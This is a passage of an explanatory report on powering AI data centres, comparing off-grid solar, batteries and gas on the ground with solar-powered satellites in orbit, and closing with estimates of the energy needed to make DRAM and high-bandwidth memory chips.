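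Handmer expected prices to keep falling. By his estimates, each doubling of production cuts solar prices by 44% and battery prices by 23%. He thought that by 2028 about $4 per watt would buy a supply with twice the necessary capacity, enough to keep the computers running more than 99.9% of the time. The panels and batteries would also take about as long to arrive as the servers, so power would no longer delay the project.

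American prices are still well above that. The 100 MW design costs about $10 per watt at S&P Global's prices, and it also needs backup for long cloudy spells. Handmer's broader point is better supported than his price, since even at $10 per watt, power costs about $100 million a year, against roughly $730 million for the hardware.

Vernon (2024), in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, took up Handmer's idea and looked for savings inside the building. The grid supplies alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, but panels, batteries and chips work with direct current, which flows one way. A conventional solar data centre would convert the panels' output to alternating current and then convert it back for the chips. In the worst data centres, power goes through five or six conversions, each of which wastes energy and needs its own equipment.

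Vernon would send 1,500-volt direct current from the panels and batteries into the building. He would divide a 100 MW site into ten blocks, each with its own panels and more than 30 battery packs, so that a fault in one block would not shut down the others. The large batteries would also replace the smaller ones that keep servers running until diesel generators start, saving about $750 per kilowatt. He estimates total savings of $100 million to $200 million.

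Direct current also has drawbacks. Its voltage never drops to zero, so electrical arcs are more dangerous and switches have to be bigger. Vernon also noted that direct-current data centres had no official standards, and few companies will build without them. The engineering company ABB built several such data centres around 2011, but interest faded because operators could get most of the benefit from smaller changes to their server racks.

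A newer version of the Newkirk study, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), supports Vernon's general approach. Its design follows an emerging industry standard. Across modelled sites in the continental United States, direct current cuts the cost of off-grid solar power by an average of 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. But those figures imply an average cost of about 50 cents per kilowatt-hour with alternating current, more than twice the 22 cents that Newkirk and colleagues had calculated for southeastern Colorado, so the choice of site affects the cost much more than the wiring does.

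### Adding gas for the dark days

In December 2024 Kyle Baranko, Duncan Campbell and three co-authors published a study in which they designed microgrids (small, self-contained power networks) that combine solar panels, batteries and gas generators to power off-grid sites. They worked for the payments company Stripe, the power company Scale Microgrids, and Paces, which helps developers find land.

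The authors released their cost calculator as offgridai-us (2024). It uses a site's weather data to simulate the output of the panels, then tracks how power flows between the panels, batteries, generators and computers, and works out the levelised cost. They ran it on thousands of combinations to find the cheapest design for each share of solar power.

A system that gets 44% of its energy from solar costs about the same as gas alone, according to *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, the authors' summary in North American Clean Energy. One that gets 90% from solar costs $23 per MWh more. For a 100 MW site, that adds about $20 million a year, less than 3% of the yearly cost of the hardware. The authors calculate that the extra spending avoids carbon dioxide emissions at about $50 a ton, similar to what large technology companies already pay for carbon offsets.

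S&P Global finds a much larger gap. At its 627 MW site in West Texas, solar and batteries cost $130 per MWh and power from an efficient gas plant costs $61, a difference of $69. Part of the disagreement is probably because Baranko and his co-authors use gas generators for the last 10% of the energy, whereas S&P Global's solar site has to store all the power it uses after dark. S&P Global also assumes that all the solar power passes through a battery that loses 20% of it, although much of that power could go straight to the computers.

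Paces searched the Southwest for land that could hold these microgrids and was close enough to a gas pipeline. It found room for 1,200 GW, and pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports that 95% of the parcels were privately owned. The cited forecasts of AI's total demand in 2030 range from 30 to 300 GW.

Reinhardt (2025) reports in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* that the study's example of a 500 MW site has 19.7 square miles of solar farms, almost the area of Manhattan. That is about 10 square kilometres per 100 MW, close to the 9.6 in the design above. At the same density, 1,200 GW would take up about 120,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Mississippi.

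Advocates of solar mainly cite speed. They think a well-planned microgrid could be running in 12 to 18 months, compared with at least three years for a new gas plant. Newkirk and colleagues accounted for this difference by adding the value of lost computing time to the cost of each power source. Off-grid solar was rarely the cheapest on energy cost alone, but with lost computing included, it was the cheapest in 85% of American locations, or in 55% if developers could build gas plants faster.

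This result depends heavily on which alternatives a developer can buy. Nieboer estimates that a year's delay costs a 100 MW site at least $840 million, enough to cover about 14 years of the solar premium, as calculated by S&P Global. Newkirk and colleagues modelled gas turbines, but many developers now buy reciprocating engines. If those engines can arrive as quickly as panels, solar loses its main advantage. Newkirk and colleagues also assume that the owner buys the chips at the start and leaves them idle during construction. A developer can partly avoid this idle time by ordering the chips later.

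### Cloudy spells and the last 1% of the electricity

Covering the worst days of the year with solar power is extremely expensive. For each of four cities, Vernon modelled a 100 MW site with 18 hours of storage, with and without diesel generators that supply about 1% of the year's electricity.

| City | Panels with diesel for about 1% | Panels without generators |
|---|---|---|
| Yuma, Arizona | 526 MW | 1,773 MW |
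| Tucson, Arizona | 583 MW | 1,477 MW |
| El Paso, Texas | 606 MW | 3,017 MW |
| San Antonio, Texas | 851 MW | 4,216 MW |

In Yuma, running the data centre without diesel takes another 1,247 MW of panels. They would cost $1.4 billion at S&P Global's price and replace only about 8,760 MWh of diesel power a year, or almost $14,000 per MWh over the life of the panels. Generators for the whole site would cost about $80 million at Vernon's figure of $800 per kilowatt.

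The comparison is somewhat biased against solar because Vernon kept the battery at 18 hours. A larger one could carry energy over from sunny days, although enough storage for three days without sun would cost about $1.5 billion. On the other hand, he used only one year of weather data, and a longer record would probably include worse days.

Vernon suggests that owners could slow the computers on the 10 to 20 days a year when power runs short, instead of buying generators. By his estimate, a data centre with its servers costs about $40,000 per kilowatt, so adding 1% more computing capacity to make up for the lost work would cost about $400 per kilowatt, half the price of generators. This suits AI training, which can run more slowly for a day. It is harder for services that customers use at all hours, though Vernon thinks operators might move some of that work to other regions.

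The owner could also store summer's surplus for winter by using it to make hydrogen and later turning the hydrogen back into electricity. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025), a preprint, considers large off-grid sites that combine hydrogen with solar panels and batteries.

Data-centre designers have traditionally wanted power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes without it a year. A solar site without backup would miss that target by a wide margin. S&P Global says that its own design would run short of power during several cloudy days in a row or when snow stayed on the panels. The design has only 4.3 megawatts of panels for each megawatt of load, so at the December yield assumed earlier it would supply three quarters of what the computers need.

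A single gas plant cannot meet the target either. S&P Global expects one to be out of service 9% of the time, or about 33 days a year, mostly for planned maintenance. Any off-grid site therefore needs spare equipment.

### Land, tariffs and control systems

Land is a small part of the cost. Newkirk and colleagues found that doubling the price of land raises the cost of solar power by less than 0.1%. Developers may have more trouble finding ten square kilometres in one place and persuading neighbours to accept a solar farm of that size than paying for the land.

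Trade barriers also make panels more expensive. In 2024, panels cost about $120 per kilowatt on the world market and up to $300 in the United States, according to Vernon. For 570 MW of panels, the difference is up to about $100 million, a tenth of the price of the whole power system.

Trade restrictions could also mean that solar is no longer quick to build. An expert told Newkirk and colleagues that existing suppliers take about 12 months to deliver a large battery order. If export restrictions forced the industry to set up new production, the expert thought that alone would take 18 to 36 months.

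Reinhardt is more concerned about controlling the equipment. A 500 MW site would have about five million panels, and operators of the public grid have had to cut the output of large solar farms after sudden electrical disturbances. He wrote in August 2025 that the software to run an off-grid site reliably did not yet exist. He estimates that a complete 500 MW site would cost $25 billion to $30 billion, too much for a test, so he proposes starting at 1 MW and working up to 100 MW, deliberately causing faults at each stage.

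### Solar sites in operation

Reinhardt knew of no data centre that ran this way when he wrote. At least one small site has since produced results. The AI cloud company Crusoe, the battery recycler Redwood Materials and the solar company Erthos built an off-grid system for four modular data centres, small units that a company can add one at a time. Crusoe's chief executive said the first units were running in about four months. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* reports that the system was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, with about 41 hours of downtime. Crusoe is now expanding the site to 24 modules.

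That is encouraging for AI training, but a few small modules are little evidence of how a site with millions of panels would perform. Other companies are still looking for customers. Latitude Media's *CleanAI is pitching hybrid microgrids for AI data centers* describes a start-up that promises to deliver a mix of solar, storage and gas in as little as 18 months.

The large off-grid AI sites now under way mostly use gas. Google, long reluctant to burn gas on site, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a campus in Armstrong County, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026).

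## Solar-powered data centres in orbit

An orbital data centre would consist of computers on satellites with their own solar panels. It could do without nearly all the spare panels, batteries and generators that an off-grid solar site needs on the ground, but its owner would have to pay for rockets, cool the chips without air or water, and manage without repairs.

### Sunlight in a dawn-dusk orbit

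A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes near the poles and stays above the line where day meets night, so Earth hardly ever comes between it and the Sun. To keep facing the Sun all year, the orbit must be sun-synchronous, which means that it turns by about one degree a day. The pull of Earth's bulge at the equator turns the orbit at this rate if engineers choose the right altitude and angle to the equator.

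The cost study *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a panel in this orbit yields three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground. A panel's rated power is its output in sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, and Forethought assumes that the panels receive it 95% of the time. A panel rated at one kilowatt would therefore yield about 31 kilowatt-hours a day, 4.8 times the average of 6.5 in the American Southwest. Real arrays lose some of that to heat and wiring. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* claims a factor of up to eight, but it compares orbit with middling latitudes, where a panel on the ground yields much less than in a desert.

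Radiation damages solar cells in orbit, which offsets part of the gain. Forethought assumes cheap silicon cells, like those on SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which lose 8% of their output each year. After five years they produce 66% of their original output, so the array needs about 50% extra capacity at the start. Even so, a kilowatt of continuous power takes only 1.6 kilowatts of panels in orbit, compared with 5.7 in the 100 MW desert design.

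### Google, Starcloud and SpaceX

Google published its plan, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes satellites that carry Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. Its example has 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 kilometres in a cluster two kilometres across, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart.

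The satellites fly so close together because chips that train a model jointly exchange so much data that each link between satellites would need to carry about 10 terabits per second. Commercial satellite links carry at most 0.1. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so a receiver ten times closer collects a hundred times as much light. At short range, this is enough for the fast transceivers that data centres already use. In a laboratory test, the Google team sent 0.8 terabits per second in each direction across a short gap. They also simulated the formation and concluded that maintaining it would take little more fuel than keeping a single satellite in position. According to 9to5Google, Google plans to test its chips and the laser links by early 2027 on two prototype satellites built with the satellite company Planet.

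The start-up Starcloud would avoid the problem of links by building one large station. In Forethought's description, rockets would deliver computing modules of about 40 MW each, which would dock to a central spine connected to a huge solar array. The modules could then exchange data by cable. But the station would have to be assembled in space, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues add that such a large structure would need extra mass for strength and would be less able to dodge debris. So far, Starcloud has flown a 60-kilogram test satellite with a single Nvidia H100, launched in 2025. The August 2026 overview *AI Infrastructure in Space* describes the company's larger platforms as under development.

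SpaceX has a far bigger plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) opened the request to public comment in February, and SpaceX answered its opponents in March in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). According to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026), the full constellation would generate 120 GW, and SpaceX revealed its first satellite design, AI1, in June.

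The FCC approved the constellation, now called Starmind, on 25 November. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed it, partly because of the risk of collisions and of satellites failing before SpaceX can dispose of them. SpaceX promised to check each satellite at a low altitude before raising it to its final orbit. It must have the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX expects to start as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

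### The price of a kilogram in orbit

All three plans depend on cheaper launches. *Crunching the numbers*, an article on the economics of orbital computing, gives SpaceX's current prices as about $1,500 per kilogram on its Falcon Heavy rocket and $3,400 on the smaller Falcon 9. SpaceX's own costs are about a quarter of those prices.

Forethought calculates how far the price has to fall before solar power in orbit is as cheap as off-grid power on the ground. A solar array like those on the newest Starlink satellites weighs 17.6 kilograms per kilowatt of continuous power and costs about $1,200 to make. At a launch price of p dollars per kilogram, each kilowatt therefore costs

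1,200 + 17.6p

Forethought estimates that a combination of solar panels, batteries and a gas turbine on the ground costs $5,590 per kilowatt. Orbit matches that at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, but costs about $27,500 per kilowatt at a launch price of $1,500 per kilogram. A ground site that uses only solar power and enough batteries for several days costs $20,307 per kilowatt, which orbit would match at a launch price of about $1,090 per kilogram.

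However, the $250 threshold is too favourable to orbit because it charges the whole cost of the ground plant to five years of computing. Most of that equipment would last about 20 years, while the satellites have to come down after five. Spreading the cost of each over its own lifetime at 7% interest lowers the break-even launch price to about $60 per kilogram.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a rougher comparison between launch costs and electricity costs. At $200 per kilogram, launching a Starlink satellite would cost about $810 per kilowatt of its solar power for each year it operates, while American data centres spend $570 to $3,000 a year on electricity per kilowatt. But this leaves out the cost of making the panels, and a Starlink satellite does not carry racks of AI servers. The comparison shows that launch costs could stop being prohibitive, and the Google team claim no more than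 this.

One estimate is that launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. For that trend to reach $200, SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tonnes, which would take about 1,800 flights of Starship, the rocket it is now testing.

Starship has two stages, and SpaceX intends to recover and reuse both. Forethought estimates the cost per kilogram from how often each stage flies:

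| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $19 |

By November 2026, SpaceX had caught three boosters but had never recovered an upper stage. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage After Booster Explodes in Gulf* (2026) describes Starship's fifteenth test flight, which launched on 13 November. The booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico, but the upper stage put 26 Starlink satellites into orbit, and the launch tower caught it when it returned about 22 hours later.

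Catching the upper stage was an important step, but the $93 estimate depends on SpaceX flying each one ten times with little repair. The stage's heat shield has to withstand more than 1,400°C on every return, and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has called a reusable shield the biggest remaining problem. SpaceX's Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times, which is encouraging, but they return at much lower speeds because they never reach orbit.

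These are also SpaceX's costs, and other companies would pay more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that if each part were used ten times, a launch would cost SpaceX about $60 per kilogram, but customers could pay almost $250 if SpaceX kept its highest estimated profit margin. Orbital computing could therefore make sense for SpaceX years before it did for Google.

### Getting rid of the heat

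In a vacuum, waste heat can leave only as infrared light, so each satellite needs radiators, large panels that glow in the infrared. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of a surface emits:

P = εσT⁴

T is the temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero, and σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10^-8. The emissivity, ε, is how well the surface radiates heat compared with a perfect emitter. Forethought uses an emissivity of 0.92 for a radiator with white paint.

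At 40°C, each square metre of radiator emits about 1,003 watts, counting both sides. Forethought subtracts 137 watts for the sunlight and the heat from Earth that the panel absorbs, which leaves 866. A satellite that uses 1 MW therefore needs 1,155 square metres of radiator, a square 34 metres on a side. Forethought slightly underestimates the heat absorbed, because paint that emits infrared well also absorbs Earth's infrared well. Correcting for this adds about 70 square metres to the radiator.

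The satellite's solar array covers about 8,150 square metres, seven times the area of its radiator. The radiator weighs 2.8 tonnes, at Forethought's figure of 2.4 kilograms per square metre, and the array weighs 17.6 tonnes.

The heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a radiator that needs 1,580 square metres at 20°C needs only 673 at 80°C. However, chips slow themselves down at around 83°C to 85°C, and the liquid that cools them has to be considerably cooler. Forethought puts the practical limit for the liquid at 40°C to 60°C.

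SpaceX's figures are hard to reconcile with that limit. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives each satellite a double-sided radiator of 110 square metres and a peak power of up to 250 kilowatts. By the same formula, the radiator would have to be at about 117°C to shed 250 kilowatts, and the chips can't run that hot. If the satellites averaged 120 kilowatts, as Ars Technica's total for the constellation implies, the radiator would be at about 56°C. SpaceX may therefore expect the satellites to reach peak power only briefly, or it may use heat pumps to make the radiator hotter than the chips.

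Forethought expects radiators to shed 175 to 360 watts of heat per kilogram, more than any yet flown. Those on the International Space Station shed about 13. The prediction relies on thin carbon-fibre panels and higher temperatures. NASA's ground tests of panels suggest about 90 watts per kilogram, so part of the expected improvement has been calculated but not tested.

Forethought says that if designers could not improve on the space station's radiators, cooling would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram. Cooling a ground site costs about $3 billion. The $8 billion figure must assume that the radiators would run hotter than they do now, because at their current 13 watts per kilogram, launching them would alone cost about $19 billion. Cooling in orbit is physically possible, but heavy radiators could make it too expensive.

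*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by building the solar cells, chips and radiator into a single panel. Neighbouring chips would be half a metre apart, close enough to exchange 0.8 terabits per second over copper wires.

### Radiation and chips that nobody can replace

Fast-moving particles damage chips in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured how much radiation a TPU could withstand by putting one in a proton beam. A shielded chip in Google's planned orbit would absorb about 150 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. The high-bandwidth memory was the first part to behave irregularly, at 2,000 rads. The rest of the chip was still working at 15,000 rads, the highest dose in the test.

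The dose depends heavily on altitude. At 800 kilometres, Forethought expects 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year even with shielding, so the memory could reach its limit within two years. The orbits of SpaceX's satellites range from about 500 to 1,002 kilometres, so the higher ones would need thicker shielding or memory that tolerates more radiation. Shielding costs much less than the chips. Forethought estimates that a 20-millimetre shell protecting $9 million of chips would cost about $200,000 to launch at $500 per kilogram.

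Particles can also change a result without breaking anything. The TPU made about one undetected error for every 17 rads, which would be about nine errors a year in orbit. If a chip answered one request per second, about one answer in three million would be wrong. This is probably acceptable for a chatbot, but in training a wrong number could spread through the whole model, and the Google team says this risk needs more study.

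Ordinary breakdowns may be more expensive. Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. A technician can replace a broken card on Earth, but in orbit it stays broken, and the panels and radiators that served it go unused. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year, so 38% would be dead after five years. If all of Meta's failures had been dead chips, the rate would have been 17% a year. Many presumably were not, but the rate in orbit is unknown.

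A reader in the online discussion *Will we really put data centers in space* also objects that a satellite's owner has to bring it down after about five years, even if its chips still work. The owner of a ground site can keep five-year-old chips running, sell them, or replace them early and keep the building and its power supply, none of which is possible with a satellite.

### Forethought's six scenarios

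Forethought combines these costs in a model of 1 GW of computing over five years. Every scenario includes $25.6 billion for chips and other computing hardware, so the scenarios differ only in their other costs. For ground sites, these are buildings, land, electricity, staff and taxes, with construction costs spread over 20 years. For orbital sites, they are satellites and launches over five years, plus 38% more of everything except the chips to make up for breakdowns.

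| Scenario | Total | Without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, on the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit at $100 per kilogram, 17% lighter hardware | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
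| Orbit at $50 per kilogram, 54% lighter hardware | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

From these results, Forethought concludes that a data centre in orbit would cost about as much as one on the ground if launch cost $100 per kilogram, one fifteenth of today's price. At that price, orbit would cost $1.8 billion less than a ground site with solar and gas, but this saving is only 5% and could easily disappear. Radiators as heavy as the space station's would add $3.5 billion, and a failure rate of 17% a year instead of 9% would add about $1.6 billion.

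Forethought says power in orbit costs the same as off-grid power on the ground when the launch price is $250 per kilogram. At that price, a data centre in orbit still costs 28% more than one on the grid. Cheap power is not enough to make orbit worthwhile, because launching the servers and radiators and dealing with breakdowns also cost money.

### Why other estimates are higher

Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space company Varda, built an online calculator that compares orbital data centres with ones on the ground. His baseline estimate is that orbital data centres cost nearly three times as much. *Orbital Compute*, an online summary of one version of the calculator, puts the costs closer together, at $891 per megawatt-hour in orbit and $398 on the ground. In that version, a 1 GW orbital site costs $31.2 billion, including $22.2 billion to launch 22.2 million kilograms at $1,000 per kilogram.

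That leaves only $9 billion for everything else, far less than the $25.6 billion Forethought allows for computing hardware, so McCalip's figures appear to leave out the chips. If both sites supply the same amount of energy, the ground site costs about $13.9 billion. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion to each site's cost gives $56.8 billion in orbit and $39.5 billion on the ground, so orbit costs 44% more. *Orbital data centers beyond the grid*, by the consultancy Bain, assumes that chips cost the same in both places and estimates a gap of roughly 50% today. It forecasts that orbit could become the cheaper option by the mid-2030s.

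Most of the remaining difference comes from the launch price. At $100 per kilogram, with nothing else changed, McCalip's orbital site would cost $11.2 billion excluding the chips, less than the site on the ground. The two sites would cost the same at about $220 per kilogram.

McCalip assumes that satellites weigh 22 kilograms per kilowatt, while Forethought's launch estimates imply about 41. Doubling McCalip's figure would halve the launch price at which orbital and ground-based data centres cost the same, to about $110, close to Forethought's $100. The two models largely agree when they use similar masses and launch prices.

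Breakdowns cost more when launches are expensive, because more launch money is wasted on each dead chip. Forethought's 38% allowance for them adds about $2.6 billion in its $100 scenario, but 38% of McCalip's $31.2 billion would be almost $12 billion.

### A shortage of energy or of permission

*Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI at the University of Virginia, argues that the AI race will require terawatts of power and presents orbital data centres as a way to relieve strained grids. The advantage of orbit could be large at that scale. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the dawn-dusk orbits have room for terawatts of computing.

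The plans so far are much smaller. SpaceX's million satellites would together generate 120 GW. At the density in the microgrid study by Baranko and his co-authors, a ground site generating that much power would take up about 12,000 square kilometres, a tenth of the suitable land that Paces found in the American Southwest. Enough energy for the whole constellation is therefore available on the ground, where it is far cheaper at today's launch prices.

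The satellites would generate much more energy in orbit than their launch uses, so launch fuel is clearly not the obstacle. Starship burns 4,500 tonnes of propellant per flight, about 1,000 tonnes of it methane, and by Forethought's estimates each flight would carry about 3.65 MW of computing. An efficient power plant could run the same computers on that methane for about 80 days, while the satellites would run for five years. This comparison leaves out the energy used to make the liquid oxygen and the satellites.

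The main advantage of putting data centres in orbit is avoiding delays on the ground, where a company may need a new set of approvals for every site. CBS News reports that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in November's elections. SpaceX, by contrast, got permission for a million satellites from a single agency in about ten months. SemiAnalysis' *To Boldly Go* argues that orbital data centres will make sense only if demand for AI far exceeds what every kind of ground site can supply. Such a gap could come from a real shortage or from permits that take too long.

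Orbital computing also faces permit limits. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American rocket launches, currently allows 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of computing. SpaceX would need about 33,000 launches to put up 120 GW. If the satellites last five years, replacing them would take about 18 launches a day. Forethought thinks regulators are more likely than not to raise the limit far enough for orbital computing to grow, but warns that so many launches could provoke opposition. Worn-out satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave behind aluminium oxide, which may damage the ozone layer. Forethought expects 100 GW of orbital computing to produce 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide as the large constellations that companies already plan.

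Satellites would also arrive too late to help with today's delays. In Forethought's slower scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 GW of computing in 2031. In its faster one, up to 100 GW is in orbit by the end of 2030. That would take more than 10,000 launches in a year, using a rocket that has made 15 test flights so far. Forethought does not expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, and it thinks chip production may be the limit after that. If so, the satellites would mostly carry chips that could have run on the ground.

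## The energy needed to make memory chips

A new source of electricity helps a company only if it has chips to run, and memory chips have been scarce since late 2025. Making them also takes electricity, roughly estimated at a little under one kilowatt-hour per gigabyte for ordinary memory and about three times as much for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A busy chip uses as much electricity as it took to make within months, but an idle one may not use that much in its working life.

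### From silicon to a finished chip

A memory chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Purifying silicon takes a lot of energy per kilogram, but a wafer weighs little. Nagapurkar and Das of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in *Economic and Embodied Energy Analysis of Integrated Circuit Manufacturing Processes*, attribute only about 4% of the energy needed to make a DRAM chip to the blank wafer. They modelled five kinds of chip and found that DRAM takes the most energy per square centimetre.

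The factory builds the circuits one layer at a time. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, cover it with a light-sensitive coating and shine light through a photomask, a plate with the pattern for that layer. Other machines etch away the unwanted film, then clean and polish the wafer before the next layer. The whole process can take more than 400 steps.

DRAM is especially demanding to make because every bit needs its own capacitor, a structure that holds electric charge. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) describes capacitors about 1,000 nanometres tall and only tens of nanometres wide. The factory has to etch billions of deep, straight holes and line each one with films a few nanometres thick.

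Nagapurkar and Das assume that the machines working on a wafer use 15 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each photomask, and that the rest of the factory, including pumps, chillers and the fans that keep dust out of the clean-room air, uses another 12.27. On these assumptions, 45% of the electricity goes to the rest of the factory, and a process with 50 photomasks would use about 1,360 kilowatt-hours per wafer. The model does not give separate figures for deposition, etching and lithography, and Nagapurkar and Das think that perhaps only the chipmakers have them.

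Purifying gases also takes energy. Nitrogen accounts for 90% of the weight of the materials a factory uses, not counting water and silicon, and for 13% of the total energy. Less than a fifth of the nitrogen goes into the machines that process wafers, where it mostly keeps particles off the wafers during cleaning.

Newer chips need more photomasks. Nagapurkar and Das found that a square centimetre of the latest DRAM in their study took twice as much energy to make as one from the early 2000s. For a long time, the energy per bit still fell quickly because the number of bits per square centimetre doubled every 18 months. But density has only doubled in the past decade, according to Patel and colleagues.

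To make HBM, the manufacturer then stacks eight or twelve dies (individual chips cut from the wafer) and connects them with more than a thousand wires that run straight through the silicon. One faulty die or misaligned joint can ruin the stack. If each of twelve layers has a 97% chance of success, only 69% of the stacks will work, and the energy used to make the good dies in the failed stacks is wasted.

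### Energy per wafer and per gigabyte

Nagapurkar and Das measure primary energy, which includes the fuel burned to generate electricity. Their range for all chips goes up to 38 megajoules per square centimetre, while their breakdown of one DRAM chip's life implies about 45, so 40 is a reasonable figure for DRAM. At that rate, a 300-millimetre wafer, with an area of 707 square centimetres, takes about 28,000 megajoules to make. If power plants turn a third of their fuel's energy into electricity, that is equivalent to 2,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The factory uses about three quarters of this, or 2,000 kilowatt-hours, and the rest is used to produce the materials.

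Older estimates are much lower. Nagapurkar and Das calculate a total for a DRAM chip that is 3.3 times the one in *The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip*, which Williams, Ayres and Heller published in 2002. The earlier study is now mainly of historical interest, since it used a different method and describes a generation of chips that factories stopped making long ago. The newer study is also becoming dated, because it models processes from around 2020.

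The energy per gigabyte depends on how much silicon a gigabyte takes up. In August 2026, Micron, one of the three companies that make nearly all HBM, described a package with two GPUs and eight twelve-layer stacks of HBM4, the newest generation. TrendForce (2026) reports that the memory has more than eight times the area of the GPUs. Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology* puts a recent Nvidia GPU die at about 814 square millimetres, or 1,628 for two. The eight stacks therefore contain about 13,000 square millimetres of silicon, which is 16.3 square centimetres per stack. Each stack holds 36 gigabytes.

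Patel and colleagues say that an HBM die is twice the size of an ordinary DRAM die with the same capacity. A gigabyte of DDR5, the current standard memory for servers and PCs, would then take up about 0.23 square centimetres. A wafer could hold around 3,100 gigabytes, and making each gigabyte would take 0.84 kilowatt-hours. That is about 10^17 times the minimum energy physically needed to erase a gigabyte of data.

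High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes more energy to make than DDR5 of the same capacity. Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design at Micron, told the Hot Chips engineering conference that it needs about three times the wafer area. He said the ratio is "definitely not getting better" (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). An HBM4 die has 256 banks (blocks of memory that can work in parallel), compared with 32 on a DDR5 die, and the extra wiring and power supply take up space.

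ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) ties the threefold figure to HBM3E, the previous generation, and attributes it to packaging and manufacturing difficulties as well as design. These difficulties help reconcile the figure with the doubling Patel and colleagues describe. If the dies are twice as large and a third of them are scrapped, HBM uses three times the silicon. S&P Global also reports a ratio of more than three, but its source is another Micron executive, so the figure is well documented but not independent of Micron.

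The claim that HBM takes five times as much energy to make has less support, and is best read as an upper limit. A Bloomberg story in The Star, *Meeting surging demand for AI memory chips has a climate cost*, attributes an estimate of "as much as" five times per gigabyte to the research firm Silicon Analysts, but gives no method. Using three times the silicon accounts for most of that figure. To reach five, each HBM wafer would have to take two thirds more energy than a DDR5 wafer, including stacking. That seems unlikely, since Nagapurkar and Das find that packaging adds only about 8% to the energy of making an ordinary DRAM chip. TechInsights' *Hybrid Bonding* also finds that a new method of joining dies adds little to emissions, and that most of the increase comes from the extra silicon.

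| | Electricity per gigabyte | Electricity per 36 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | 0.84 kWh | 30 kWh |
| HBM at three times the energy | 2.5 kWh | 90 kWh |
| HBM at five times the energy | 4.2 kWh | 151 kWh |

### Energy and carbon

Memory makers usually publish carbon emissions, which are a poor substitute for energy figures. *Embodied Carbon Accounting through Spatial-Temporal Embodied Carbon Models* (2023) divides a chip's carbon footprint into gases that escape from the factory, the production of raw materials, and electricity use multiplied by the carbon intensity of the local grid. Some of the gases contain fluorine and trap far more heat than carbon dioxide.

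A chip factory's carbon emissions depend on its grid as well as on how much energy it uses. At the intensities that Nagapurkar and Das give, generating 2,000 kilowatt-hours emits about 900 kilograms of carbon dioxide on the American grid and 1,340 on the Chinese grid. SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, cut its direct and electricity-related emissions per gigabyte by a third between 2021 and 2024, but better gas filters or cleaner power could have achieved that without saving any energy.

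Carbon figures can still provide a rough check. SK Hynix reported 47.5 grams of carbon dioxide per gigabyte for an older type of low-power memory. Even if all of that came from electricity, at the carbon intensity of American electricity, the energy used would be only 0.1 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, an eighth of the estimate for DDR5.

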